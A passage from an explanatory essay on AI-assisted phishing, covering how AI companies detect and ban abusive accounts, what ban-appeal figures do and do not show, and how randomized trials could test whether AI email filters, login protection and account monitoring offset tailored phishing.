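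Anthropic's *Threat intelligence* page says the company looks for suspicious activity, investigates it, bans the accounts involved and uses the findings to improve its safeguards. Where relevant, the company also shares findings with governments and others. This can help people who don't use Anthropic's products, for instance if an email provider learns which addresses a banned customer was using. But OpenAI notes that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models for different parts of an operation, so one company may see a request to research a target while another sees the request to write the email.

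Bans can also hit innocent users. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* records about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025, of which 1,700 succeeded, or roughly 3 percent. The appeals cover all kinds of violations. Their success rate doesn't measure how often bans are mistaken, since some wrongly banned users never appeal and the company may wrongly reject others who do. AI companies now publish many examples of criminals they have caught, but these don't show what share they miss, which is the larger gap in the evidence.

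### What would settle the balance

Attackers may benefit from language models before defenders do. Heiding and colleagues point out that organisations need infrastructure, new policies and their users' trust before they can rely on AI filters, while an attacker can start immediately and learn quickly from each attempt. The defenders' disadvantage is probably smaller for people who use a large email provider, which can improve the filter for millions of accounts at once.

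Researchers could test whether filters cancel the gain from tailoring by randomly assigning consenting organisations' mailboxes to their existing filter or to one that also uses a current language model. They would send harmless imitations of generic and tailored phishing and count how many of each reached the inbox and drew a click. Tailoring would have lost its value if its higher click rate no longer made up for the messages the filter stopped and the extra cost of producing tailored messages.

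The trial would also need a large sample of real, legitimate mail. To show with 95 percent confidence that a filter's false alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, researchers would need to test about 3,000 legitimate messages and get no false alarms. They should repeat the test over several months, using different attack methods and legitimate mail written both with and without AI help. A filter that works on one collection of mail may fail on another.

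Companies could test login protection by introducing it in randomly chosen departments first and comparing how many accounts attackers took over. Banks could do the same with payment delays and measure how much money customers lost. AI companies could test their account monitoring by letting independent testers open accounts that imitate a phishing pipeline without sending anything to real people. The companies could then publish how many of these accounts they detected, how many messages each produced before detection, and how many honest customers they banned by mistake over the same period.
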